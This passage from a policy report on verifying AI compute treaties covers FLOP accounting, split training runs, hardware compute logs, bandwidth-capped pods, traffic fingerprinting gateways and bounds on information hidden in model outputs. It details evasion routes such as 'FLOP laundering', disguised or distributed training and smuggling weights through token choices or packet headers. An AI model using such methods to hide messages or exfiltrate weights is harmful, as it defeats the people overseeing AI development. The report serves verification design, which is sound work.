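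### One model on both sides of the limit

Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP, then improves it with synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The limit is 10^26, and the running total depends on where the developer stops counting:

| Item | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 × 10^25 | 7.0 × 10^25 |
| Updating the weights in later training | 0.5 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^25 |
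| Attempts during reinforcement learning | 1.0 × 10^25 | 8.5 × 10^25 |
| Synthetic data that the developer kept | 0.2 × 10^25 | 8.7 × 10^25 |
| Synthetic data that the developer discarded | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| Training the teacher model that wrote the data | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.35 × 10^26 |
| Failed runs | 6.0 × 10^25 | 1.95 × 10^26 |

Under the European Commission's cumulative definition, the total is 1.05 × 10^26, which exceeds the limit only because the discarded samples count. If the developer published all of its synthetic data, the total would fall to 8.5 × 10^25 without any change to the model. For models without systemic risk, the Commission uses a narrower definition that covers only the compute directly contributing to weight updates. Under a treaty that adopted this definition, the model's total would be 7.5 × 10^25, or 8.5 × 10^25 if the attempts count.

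Excluding the teacher's compute from the student's total creates only a limited loophole if the limit applies to every model, because the teacher must also stay below it. But a prover could train a teacher with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, use it to train a student with almost as much compute, and have both models pass. Counting the teacher in full would prevent this, but it would also put small models over the limit whenever they learned from a large one, even though a small student usually isn't as capable as its teacher. The better rule depends on whether the parties want to limit the effort behind a model or its capabilities.

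The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider whose model really took 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP could therefore report 8.1 × 10^25 in good faith. A treaty verifier using the same margin could be confident that a model was below 10^26 only if the reported figure was 7.7 × 10^25 or less.

Providers can estimate the compute for a job from chip time and utilisation, as in a cloud audit, or from the design of the model:

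C ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

For the example model, with 400 billion weights and 29 trillion tokens of pre-training data, this formula gives 7.0 × 10^25. The hardware method gives the same figure for 30,000 of the example chips running for 67.5 days at 40% utilisation. Erben and colleagues would require both estimates, because a large gap between them may reveal a false report. A gap can also be an innocent mistake, such as using the developer's HFU of 53% instead of its MFU of 40%, which would raise the hardware estimate to 9.3 × 10^25.

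Comparing the estimates wouldn't reveal a split run, since each part would pass. Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. A model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP behind it should perform better than one with 4 × 10^25. But Seferis and Fist cite research suggesting that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. The prover could therefore explain a threefold gap by claiming to be a year ahead of its competitors, which might be true of an honest developer.

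### A counter that travels with the data

Petrie and Aarne propose hardware that would work out the total itself, so that the verifier wouldn't have to rely on the prover's account of which job led to which. Each chip would have a flexHEG guarantee processor (described in *Keeping a ledger that counts each chip-hour once*) that counts the chip's operations and monitors the data going in and out. The counter has four steps:

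1. The device switches off for long enough to lose everything in its memory, then starts again empty.
2. It creates a new identifier for the session and sets its own count to zero.
3. Whenever it sends data to another device, it attaches its whole log. The log lists every source that could have influenced the data, with a FLOP count for each.
4. When it receives data, it adds any new sources to its own log. If a source is already in the log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

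For a device A that receives data from B, the rule for every source s is:

A's count for s = max(A's count for s, B's count for s)

The compute behind A's data is the sum of all the counts in A's log. Petrie and Aarne give an example to show why the sources have to stay separate. One device does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second device, which does 1,000 more and sends its own result back.

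| Event | A's log | B's log | With a single running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | Empty | A has 2,000 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000 | B has 2,000 |
| B does 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | B has 3,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A adds 3,000 to its own 2,000 and has 5,000 |

The separate logs give the right answer, 3,000. The running total gives 5,000 because it counts A's first 2,000 operations twice. Keeping the higher of two running totals would work here but not in every case. If A did 2,000 operations and B independently did 1,000 before they combined their results, the higher total would be 2,000, although 3,000 operations went into the result.

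Merged models raise the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a developer averages the weights of two models that each have 6 × 10^25 FLOP behind them. Adding these gives 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the limit. But if both models started from one base model that took 4 × 10^25, the base should count only once, and the correct total is 8 × 10^25. The overlap would be visible in the logs, because both models' logs contain the same sources for the base model.

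A saved checkpoint would carry a signed copy of its log, so the counter could detect a run split into consecutive jobs. When the second job loads the first job's weights, it also loads the log. By the end of the third job, the log adds up to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, whatever the prover calls the three jobs.

Each source needs 16 bytes for its identifier and 12 for its count, so a log with a million sources takes about 28 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne round this to 30 and consider it small compared with the gigabytes that chips typically exchange. The log would be a heavier burden on devices that send many short messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate devices could summarise groups of sources, but any source that belonged to two groups would be counted twice.

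A device may also send data while it is still calculating, so the attached log could be out of date before the last of the data leaves. The device would therefore add an allowance to its count for the operations still to come, and stop sending if it used up the allowance. This makes the count slightly too high, but the error doesn't grow as data passes between devices, because each recipient keeps the higher count instead of adding the two.

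### Too high for some models, too low for others

The log includes all work that could have influenced a result, even work that didn't. This makes it suitable for showing that a compute limit was not exceeded. If at most 8 × 10^25 FLOP could have contributed to a model, the actual total is below a limit of 10^26 FLOP, and the verifier doesn't need the exact figure.

The drawback is that an honest prover can easily appear to exceed the limit. Suppose the fleet does two unrelated runs of 6 × 10^25 FLOP each, and near the end a device in one run reads a file from the other. That device's log will then add up to about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and so will the logs of all the devices it sends data to. If the fleet let all its work mix for a quarter, every log could approach 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, including the log of a tiny experiment. To avoid this, the prover would have to keep its jobs strictly separate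 and restart the devices between them.

The count can also be too low, because it leaves out work on messages that a device never sends. Petrie and Aarne's example is failed attempts at generating synthetic reasoning. If a device writes several samples and sends the best one, its log includes the operations for all of them. But if all its samples fail and it sends nothing, no other device receives a record of that work. In the example model, the discarded samples took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If they all came from devices that sent nothing, the log would show 1.17 × 10^26 FLOP, including the teacher's training, instead of 1.35 × 10^26. If the verifier then subtracted the teacher's training to follow the Commission's definition, the model would pass at 8.7 × 10^25, although its total under that definition is 1.05 × 10^26. Requiring every device in a job to send its log, even when its samples failed,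 would close most of this gap.

### Hidden compute in outside data

If devices accepted data without a log and treated it as new, a prover could easily defeat the counter by saving a partly trained model, removing its log and loading the weights again as if they were training data. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering". To prevent it, the device would record the hash and size of any outside data as a separate entry, and the prover would later have to show where the data came from.

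One option is for an auditor to inspect the data, perhaps by checking the sources of a random sample, and then sign a statement that people had produced it. The hash in the statement has to match the one in the log. Random sampling would work well against a crude attempt to hide weights in the data. At 2 bytes per weight, the example model takes up 800 gigabytes. Its 29 trillion training tokens take up roughly 116,000 gigabytes at 4 bytes each, so hidden weights would make up about 0.7% of the data. An auditor who could recognise them would have a 99.9% chance of finding some in 1,000 random pieces.

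A prover is harder to detect if it passes on a model's abilities through ordinary-looking text that the model wrote. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data, and an auditor would have the same difficulty telling them apart.

The other option is for the device to accept outside data only if an auditor or a public blockchain can confirm that the data's hash has existed for a certain time. Petrie and Aarne think that a delay of a few seconds might be enough to hinder a parallel split, because the groups need to exchange data regularly. Hindering a split in sequence might take a delay of months. A chat service can't wait that long for its customers' questions, so devices would have to accept small amounts of unexplained data and log the amounts to keep them from building up.

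Petrie and Aarne calculate that, with a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a delay of three months, a prover would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP. But ten runs have only nine gaps between them, so the waits add up to 27 months rather than 30, unless the first run also has to wait for its data. The runs also take time. At 40% utilisation, the example fleet needs about 29 days for each run, which brings the total to around 36 months. A fleet of a million chips would need about 28 months in total.

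Seferis and Fist would consider a delay of three years or more "effectively safe", because the state of the art would have advanced by then. But a prover that only wanted to reach 2 × 10^26 would wait only once. With the example fleet, it would finish in about five months and could use its chips for permitted work while it waited.

### Looking for split runs at cloud providers

Seferis and Fist propose a way to detect split runs without new hardware. They assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can support frontier training, that these providers know who their customers are, and that they share anonymised information about large jobs with each other or a regulator. They also assume that a developer wants to finish its model within about 18 months.

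Each provider would first sort its jobs by total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between servers. A job that exceeds all three thresholds counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as potential training. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 for individual jobs, to catch the parts of a split run. The threshold for operations per second would be low enough that a frontier run below it would take at least three or four years.

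The second stage adds up each customer's jobs, combining those that ran one after another and those that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a certain amount of data. If any combination exceeds the limit for total operations or operations per second, the customer goes on a list for inspection. The three jobs of 4 × 10^25 FLOP add up to 1.2 × 10^26, so this method would flag them even if they ran at different providers.

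It would also flag three unrelated jobs of the same size, because it doesn't check whether one job used the weights from another. Large inference jobs can count as potential training too. A developer with a fleet like the one in the example would therefore be on the list almost permanently. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because only a few companies can afford frontier training, but inspectors would still have to trace where each model's weights came from.

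Seferis and Fist also consider disguised training, such as a job with fake internet traffic that makes it look like inference. They argue that a disguise can add activity but can't reduce the operations, speed or bandwidth that the training needs. This is convincing for the total number of operations but less so for bandwidth, since developers can redesign training so that groups of chips communicate less. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if the groups hardly needed to communicate.

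The paper contains no experiments, so its conclusion that detection is "probably both feasible and practical" rests on its assumptions. Seferis and Fist note that the available datasets of cloud workloads don't represent frontier training. The method covers only rented chips and searches one customer's jobs at a time. A provider that failed to connect a customer's shell companies would search each company's jobs separately. If each company trained one specialist part of a model and exchanged nothing with the others until the end, every provider would see an independent job below the limit. Only the history of the combined weights would show the total compute.

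## Ruling chips out by limiting their connections

A verifier can deduct a chip's hours without finding out what the chip did if it can establish that the chip could not have helped with a large training run. The deduction doesn't depend on how efficiently the prover's jobs ran or whether its log is complete.

Scher and Thiergart would limit the chips' connections by dividing a data centre into pods. Inside a pod of, for example, 128 chips, the connections run at the usual 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s) or more. The connection between the pod and everything else carries only about 1 megabit per second (Mb/s), which is 125 kilobytes (KB) per second. Working alone, a pod of 128 example chips at 40% utilisation would need about 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. But the example fleet would make 781 pods, so the slow connections have to stop them from working together.

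The idea comes from the "fixed set", a 2024 proposal by Kulp and colleagues for manufacturers to build chips that communicate at high speed only with an approved group of other chips. Scher and Thiergart put the limit in the networking equipment instead. Their version works with chips already in use, but inspectors have to enter the building. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes secure hardware that could verify how a cluster is connected and limit how many chips can join it.

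### Text and training updates

In the most common way of spreading training over many chips, each pod has its own copy of the model and processes different data. After every step, the pods average the changes they have computed for the weights. During inference, a pod only has to receive prompts and send answers.

Scher and Thiergart compare the two using Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per weight, one update takes up:

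405 × 10^9 × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes (GB)

A training step takes about 6.2 seconds, so each pod has to send and receive about 131 GB per second. The inference estimate starts from a published rate of 5,000 prompt tokens per second on 16 chips, which would be 40,000 on a 128-chip pod. At 17 bits per token, the pod receives 85 KB per second, so training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth. A limit of 125 KB per second lets the prompts through, but a single training update would take 75 days.

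A prover could also give each pod a few layers of one model and pass the intermediate results between pods. These results are smaller than weight updates, but each token still requires sending thousands of numbers. Scher and Thiergart calculate that the limit would allow about 12 tokens per second, or 1,250 if the prover compressed the results a hundredfold. Meta's training was about 2,000 times faster than the higher rate.

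### Installing the limit and living with it

The operator would replace the equipment that joins the pods with devices that have a physical switch between a slow and a fast setting. Cameras would monitor the switches, and inspectors would visit at random to look for extra cables and radio transmitters. Inspectors would also check the supply chain for the slow cables, in case someone had made them faster than they appeared. A 5G phone connection can reach 500 Mb/s, enough for some kinds of distributed training, so each pod might need a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Inspectors would not need to see any code, weights or data. Scher and Thiergart think the system could be ready in less than two years.

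The fast setting exists because loading Llama 3.1 405B at 1 Mb/s would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing fast transfers perhaps once every 48 hours and leave the details to later work. But if pods could send data out during the fast period, they could train separately for two days and then exchange complete updates in under 20 seconds. The fast channel should therefore carry data only into the pod. Clymer, in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, would reserve it for models on an approved list.

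The limit would hardly affect text services, but a one-megabyte image would occupy a pod's entire outgoing connection for eight seconds, and video would be impractical. Operators could put image and video models in separate pods with other kinds of monitoring, but the verifier would have to account for those pods' hours in some other way. The equipment should be cheap. It is also easy to remove, which is convenient if the rules change but means that a state leaving the agreement could soon restore its large clusters.

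### Training with less communication

The most serious threat to connection limits is that developers no longer have to exchange updates at every step. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google researchers introduced in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The groups then share the total change in their weights, combine the changes and continue from the result. Exchanging updates every 100 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic a hundredfold.

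Compression further reduces the bandwidth needed. A group of chips can send only the largest changes, round them to a few bits, and save whatever it left out for the next exchange. It can also send one part of the model at a time while the chips keep working. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, one combination of these methods cuts bandwidth by a factor of 100.

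*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest training run of this kind, for a model with 72 billion weights trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 groups took part at a time over the internet, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. In each round, they trained for 20 minutes (30 steps) and then exchanged updates, which took 70 seconds on average. Each exchange had taken 8.3 minutes for INTELLECT-1, an earlier model with 10 billion weights.

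Covenant-72B performed roughly as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way on almost twice as much data. It scored higher than Llama 2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%), but lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6% against 84.3%). The models differed in their data and training recipes, so we can't isolate the effect of slow connections from these scores. The run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 0.5% of the limit in the example. The company 0G cites a test of another framework, DiLoCoX, on a model with 107 billion weights, but that test did not produce a finished model.

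Google's more controlled comparisons use smaller models. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion weights, with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. A 5-billion-weight model averaged 69.8% on text tests, compared with 70.1% for ordinary training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 12-billion-weight model that Google trained across four American regions over connections of 2–5 Gb/s.

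In the Google system, groups can use different types of chips, join partway through, or drop out without stopping the others. A prover could therefore use unexplained hours scattered across a fleet, and a run might continue even if one of its sites were discovered.

### The example recalculated

Covenant-72B's groups sent one in every 64 weight changes, using 14 bits for each one sent. At that rate, an update for a model with 405 billion weights would be about 11 GB. The table applies this to the 128-chip pods, along with Scher and Thiergart's own rough allowance for low-communication training.

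| Method | Size of update | Time between updates | Bandwidth needed | Multiple of the 1 Mb/s limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 810 GB | 6.2 seconds | 131 GB per second | 1,000,000 |
| 100 times smaller, every 100 steps | 8.1 GB | 10 minutes | 13 MB per second | 105 |
| Covenant-72B's compression, every 30 steps | 11 GB | 3 minutes | 60 MB per second | 480 |
| Covenant-72B's compression, every 500 steps | 11 GB | 52 minutes | 3.6 MB per second | 29 |
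| Covenant-72B's compression, as often as the limit allows | 11 GB | 25 hours | 125 KB per second | 1 |

The original DiLoCo experiments used 500 steps between updates, on a model with only 150 million weights. Even if that interval worked for a model 2,700 times larger, the pods would need 29 times the permitted bandwidth. To stay within the limit, they would have to train separately for about 14,000 steps at a time.

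Long gaps between updates can make a model much worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports tests on a model with 1.5 billion weights trained over slow connections. Updating every 1,000 steps instead of every 100 raised the chips' utilisation from 36% to 85%, but it also raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 18.65 to 28.17. Larger models seem to tolerate gaps better, though nobody has published a test with gaps close to 14,000 steps.

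Clymer is less confident that such gaps would stop a prover, because the pods could specialise. A pod that learns programming may not need frequent updates from one that learns chemistry. Clymer cites a study that trained specialist models for about 10,000 chip-hours each before merging them successfully. A 128-chip pod would take 78 hours to do that much training, long enough to send three of the 11 GB updates. The 1 Mb/s limit therefore looks adequate against the methods developers have demonstrated for training a single large model, but may not be against a model assembled from specialists. The parties to an agreement would have to review the limit regularly.

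### Many small sites below the monitoring threshold

A prover could also avoid inspected pods by spreading its run over sites too small for anyone to monitor. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, May 2026) models an evader that is limited to the equivalent of 16 H100s per site and 100 Mb/s internet connections, and must finish within about two years.

Rahman multiplies the operations the chips perform by an efficiency factor to get the compute that would have had the same effect in one data centre. Most of the efficiency loss comes from averaging many copies of the model that have learned from different data. A second adjustment accounts for the limited memory at each site, which makes the model too small for its training budget. The operations in the table follow from Rahman's efficiency factors.

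| Sites | Hardware cost | Operations performed (FLOP) | Equivalent in one data centre | Equivalent after adjusting for model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 34 | $31 million | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 101 | $91 million | 8.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

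Rahman concludes that evading a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take $3.8 billion of hardware. But if the limit counts operations performed, as laws do, about 125 sites costing some $110 million could exceed it. Parshall's estimate is similar, at 131 groups of 16 chips. The resulting model, though, would be only roughly as good as one trained in a single data centre with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Even the $3.8 billion network would produce a model equivalent to only 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer could therefore break the rule fairly cheaply this way, but would have to spend a great deal to get the capabilities it is meant to prevent.

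These figures are uncertain at the top end. The efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 groups and 16 billion weights, and Rahman extrapolates to as many as 250 times more groups. The model also assumes that the evader has enough good training data, which may be hard to get at 10^26 FLOP.

Slower connections make evasion much more expensive. To match 10^25 FLOP done in one data centre, an evader would need $31 million of hardware at 100 Mb/s but $2.8 billion at 10 Mb/s. Rahman still advises against bandwidth caps, because hidden sites can pass for ordinary broadband customers and slowing everyone's internet would be an extreme measure. Those objections don't apply to declared pods, where inspectors can examine every cable. For hidden sites, Rahman prefers tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers and inspecting suspicious places at short notice.

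### Samples for reinforcement learning

A pod that can only run inference can still help to train a model. In reinforcement learning, generating the model's attempts at tasks is inference, and the results are usually text, which the slow connection is designed to let through. Clymer considers a developer that generates attempts on the 95% of its chips under verification and updates the weights on the other 5%, in secret data centres. Training might continue almost as efficiently as before, because the model learns little from most attempts and the developer can discard them. Scher and Thiergart saw that synthetic data creates a similar weakness. If generating the data takes most of the compute behind a model, limits on exchanging updates barely slow the model's development.

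If an agreement counts the attempts towards a model's total (see *Adding up all the compute behind one model*), pods can contribute to a forbidden run without exchanging any weight updates, which affects what the verifier may deduct. At 10% utilisation, 30,000 of the example chips could use 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP generating attempts in a quarter.

A lower limit would help somewhat. Clymer estimates from Google's traffic that about 100 chips need only 20 KB per second for text. Scher and Thiergart think software could compress text to less than one bit per token, which would cut what a busy 128-chip pod needs from 85 KB to about 5 KB per second. At that rate, an 11 GB update would take 26 days. Even a new version of a small 3 GB model would take a week to deliver, compared with less than seven hours at 1 Mb/s. But the attempts would compress just as well as customers' answers, so the lower limit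 would mainly delay new weights entering the pods.

Smaller pods restrict which models can make the attempts. Eight H100s don't have enough memory to run Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits per weight, so a pod of that size couldn't use the model to generate attempts or serve customers without compressing it. An operator whose business depends on large models would face this restriction in its daily operations.

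The remaining replies involve checking what the pods do. Clymer thinks any one of three measures would probably make training impractical with current algorithms:

- accounting for more than 95% of the chips' computation or memory
- erasing the chips' memory every few minutes, before a new model can finish loading
- re-running enough of the declared inference to leave less than 0.01% of the output unexplained

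Clymer at first knew of no prototype that met these standards, but later judged it feasible to develop such prototypes at short notice. The first measure largely defeats the purpose of pods, which was to avoid accounting for what the chips did. The third requires devices that record the traffic (see *Monitoring what enters, leaves and stays in a data centre*). Connection limits alone are therefore enough only if the agreement is about exchanging weight updates. If it also covers the computing behind reinforcement learning, the verifier needs evidence of what the pods produced.

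### Switched-off chips, inference-only chips and small clusters

Chips that are switched off can't generate attempts either, so the verifier can deduct their hours under any definition of training compute. In the example, 10,000 of the chips are off. If they were running, they would draw about 12 MW, which a power meter would almost certainly detect. But the meter would also show no draw from them if the prover had moved them to another building. Inspectors must therefore count the chips when they seal the power supply and again when they remove the seal, and watch the exits in between. The deduction should cover only the hours between the two counts.

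Owners could keep earning money from inference-only chips, which Scher and Thiergart list among the technologies that need early development. The verifier could deduct these chips from an account of weight updates if inspectors had examined the design, compared a random sample of chips with it, and confirmed that the prover could not restore the missing functions with new software or extra connections. Even a sound design would not solve the problem of reinforcement learning, and Clymer suggests that developers might be able to train models through a kind of evolution that uses only inference. If that worked at scale, the verifier could no longer deduct these chips.

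Agreements exempt small clusters for convenience, not because they can't take part. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would require registration only for clusters above the equivalent of 16 H100s. The United States once proposed a much looser rule, under which companies would report clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations per second and had connections faster than 300 Gb/s. The whole example fleet only just reaches 10^20 operations per second, and if its chips had connections of 300 Gb/s or slower, its owner would not have had to report it at any size.

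A threshold based on speed alone also favours chips with a lot of memory. Fifty older A100s are slightly slower than 16 H100s but have 4,000 GB of memory instead of 1,280, so they can hold a much larger model. Rahman recommends registering any cluster that exceeds either the speed or the memory of 16 H100s. Evading a 10^25 limit would then cost about 50% more and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.

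The total number of exempt chips affects the balance more than the size of each site. A party with 1,000 exempt sites of 16 chips each could do 5 × 10^25 FLOP in a quarter at 40% utilisation, which is half the limit, so the verifier has to keep those chip-hours in the unexplained remainder. A party with only 1,000 chips in total would need eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the verifier can reasonably ignore them. The verifier can do this only if it knows how many chips the party has, so even an exempt owner's purchases need to appear in the chip register.

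## Monitoring what enters, leaves and stays in a data centre

Most of the methods so far are meant to establish what the chips did. Several recent proposals are designed for a verifier who may never know this for certain, and who instead checks whether the results of hidden work could have left the data centre or stayed inside it. A prover that trains a model in secret has to send the weights somewhere or keep them in the data centre's memory, so a verifier can monitor the cables and check the memory.

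Such monitoring supports a narrower claim than "We trained nothing above X". A prover could do a run above X and then lose the model when the verifier has the memory wiped. This would violate a treaty that forbids such runs, and the verifier might never find out. The parties may accept this, since the prover gains little from a model it no longer has.

Monitoring what leaves the building is less effective if the prover uses a hidden model inside it. The model might spend weeks on a research problem, and its answer would be far smaller than the model itself. A leak of 1 kilobit per second would take about 200 years to send out the 800 GB example model, but it could carry 11 megabytes of text a day, enough for a dozen novels. Developers could also train thousands of small models on separate groups of chips and send out only the experimental results, as Clymer notes in *Can governments quickly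 and cheaply slow AI training?*. Monitoring the building therefore doesn't replace compute accounting, which limits how much hidden work there can be.

### Fingerprinting the traffic

Harack, Trager and colleagues proposed "digital perimeters", which commit the prover to the traffic that crosses a cluster's boundary. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, turn this kind of idea into a design for a device they call a Secure Gateway Device. Every cable between the data centre and the outside world would pass through one. It works as follows:

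1. The data centre decrypts incoming traffic as usual, then passes it to the gateway. Outgoing traffic takes the same route in reverse.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet that the prover could choose freely. A packet is a small unit of network data, and its header contains delivery details such as a port number. Many port numbers would work equally well, so a prover could use its choices to spell out a message.
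3. The gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them can't carry a message either.
4. It computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets and sends the verifier only the hashes.
5. The prover keeps the contents, along with a list of the prompts and answers that belong to each hash.
6. The verifier later picks some hashes at random. For each one, the prover loads the records into a secure facility, which repeats the computation, rebuilds the packets and checks that they give the same hash.

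Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and the data centre sends answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier picks that hash, the prover has to load the records for both answers.

The new header values in step 2 have to be unpredictable, because an attacker who can guess them may be able to hijack a connection. But if either side picked them alone, it could hide a message in them. The two sides therefore each commit to a random number and then reveal it. They combine the numbers by writing a 1 wherever the digits differ and a 0 wherever they match, so if the prover's number is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can control the result as long as the other picks at random.

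The gateway does not alter the contents of incoming traffic, so a prover can hide instructions or data in ordinary prompts and send them into the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

### Doing without a shared processor

A verifier wants its own device on the cable, but the prover will suspect that device of copying trade secrets. A chip that both sides trusted would solve the problem, but Cankaya's system overview for MIRI gives reasons to doubt that anyone can make one. Researchers have sabotaged chips by changing only the impurities in the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

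The gateway design relies on optical splitters instead. A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused so that each carries some of the light. It contains no logic, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. The verifier's processor calculates the hashes, and a splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the processor sends. The prover has the same traffic, so it can recalculate the hashes and will notice if the processor sends anything else.

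The timing or colour of the light could still carry a secret signal. To prevent this, the prover's own equipment receives the hashes and retransmits them. Another splitter lets the verifier's processor check that the prover hasn't changed them. Each side has to trust only its own electronics and some glass parts.

Cankaya's overview applies the same principle to the facility that checks the records. The prover, the verifier and a third party would each supply a small cluster, and no result would leave unless all three agreed. Within each cluster, a simple device would hold the declared answer and pass only the inputs to a fast AI chip. Even a tampered-with AI chip couldn't fake a match, because it would never receive the declared answer. There is a precedent in nuclear verification, where a system called CIVET analysed a warhead's radiation and showed inspectors only whether it had passed.

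Such a system doesn't have to be unbreakable. The overview assumes a cheat that wants to stay in the agreement, so the verifier only needs:

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain from cheating

This assumption is plausible for a treaty that both sides value, but a state could build a replica of the system and test attacks on it until one worked reliably.

Some people doubt that such elaborate verification is necessary. *notes on software based compute usage verification* suggests putting the chips in a data centre in Greenland and having an American and a Chinese technician set up each one together. This might well be simpler if both governments wanted to run the same known model, but it is much less useful for monitoring existing data centres, where companies run models that they won't show to anyone.

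### Storage, cost and missing parts

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for a data centre the size of the example fleet, with 100,000 chips each generating 2,000 tokens per second. They assume the least efficient case, in which every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of packaging. The prover would have to store 1,260 petabytes (1.26 billion gigabytes) a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

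The verifier would need 200 petabytes to store the hashes if each packet had its own, but only 2 petabytes if each hash covered 100 packets. Grouping more packets under each hash also protects the prover's secrets. A language model has only around 200,000 possible tokens, so a verifier could calculate the hash of each one in advance and look up what a single-token packet contained. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could work out any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens from its hash within a month. However, larger groups require the facility to repeat more work for each challenge.

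A small team of engineers should be able to build a demonstration device in a few months, and the parts should cost less than the engineers' time. Nobody has built one yet, but most of the components exist. The stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic in Frankfurt, and researchers have cleaned packet headers at 100 gigabits per second with a reprogrammed network switch. A treaty would probably require a version that uses fixed circuits instead of software, and according to Cankaya's overview, nobody has made one.

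The design suits inference better than training. For inference, the overview suggests drawing the boundary around pods of a few hundred chips, because most of what needs to cross it is text. In training, the chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, so either the boundary has to enclose the whole cluster or the verifier has to tap the fast internal cables. Xia and colleagues know of no published design that commits to the data on those cables as it passes. They also note that a recent plan for verifying frontier training includes taps that can keep up with the traffic among its open problems.

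Taps also don't capture data that leaves some other way, such as by radio or through the power supply. Cankaya recommends filters on the power lines and jamming devices, and considers it much more realistic to hold such leaks below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. Leaks that slow would keep a large model from getting out, but could still carry the text of a dozen novels a day.

### Measuring how much an answer could hide

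Once the gateway has cleaned up the headers and timing, the largest remaining leak is the text itself. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues call it "the one channel you can't easily restrict", because the servers exist to send text to customers. A prover could hide a secret model's weights in the wording of its answers, as a thief would to smuggle out stolen weights.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, would measure how much information could leave a data centre without being explained by permitted computation. All traffic passes through a device that records commitments to it. The verifier picks an output at random, and the prover has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. The better the prediction, the less information the output can contain from any other source.

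Information theory makes this precise. If the permitted computation gives a token the probability p, the token contains this much unexplained information:

unexplained bits = −log₂ p

A token the computation predicts with certainty has 0 unexplained bits. A token that had a 50% chance has 1, because the prover could have used the choice to answer one yes-or-no question. A token the verifier can't predict at all has about 17, if the model has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens.

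In a 1,000-token answer, for example, a verifier that knows the random seed might find that the permitted computation gives 99.9% probability to each of 980 tokens, and that the other 20 are ties between two tokens. The 980 contribute about 1.4 bits in total and the ties contribute 20, so the answer has room for about 21 hidden bits, or 0.02 bits per token. Without any check, it would have room for about 17,000. A prover that hides more than 21 bits has to pick less likely tokens, which increases the number of unexplained bits.

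The ICML proposal outlines a plan for a prototype, and the best measurement comes from separate work by Rinberg and colleagues. They found that their check on a 30-billion-weight model left less than 0.5% of the output's capacity available for hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues convert this to 0.005 × 17 = 0.085 bits per token, which they round to 0.1.

Even this small amount adds up across a large fleet. The table assumes that 30,000 of the example chips each write 2,000 tokens per second, and that the prover controls every answer and wants to send out the 800 GB model.

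| Check on the output | Hidden bits per token | Hidden data per second | Time to send the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 1,020 megabits | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% of the output unexplained | 0.085 | 5.1 megabits | 15 days |
| 0.01% of the output unexplained | 0.0017 | 0.1 megabits | 2 years |

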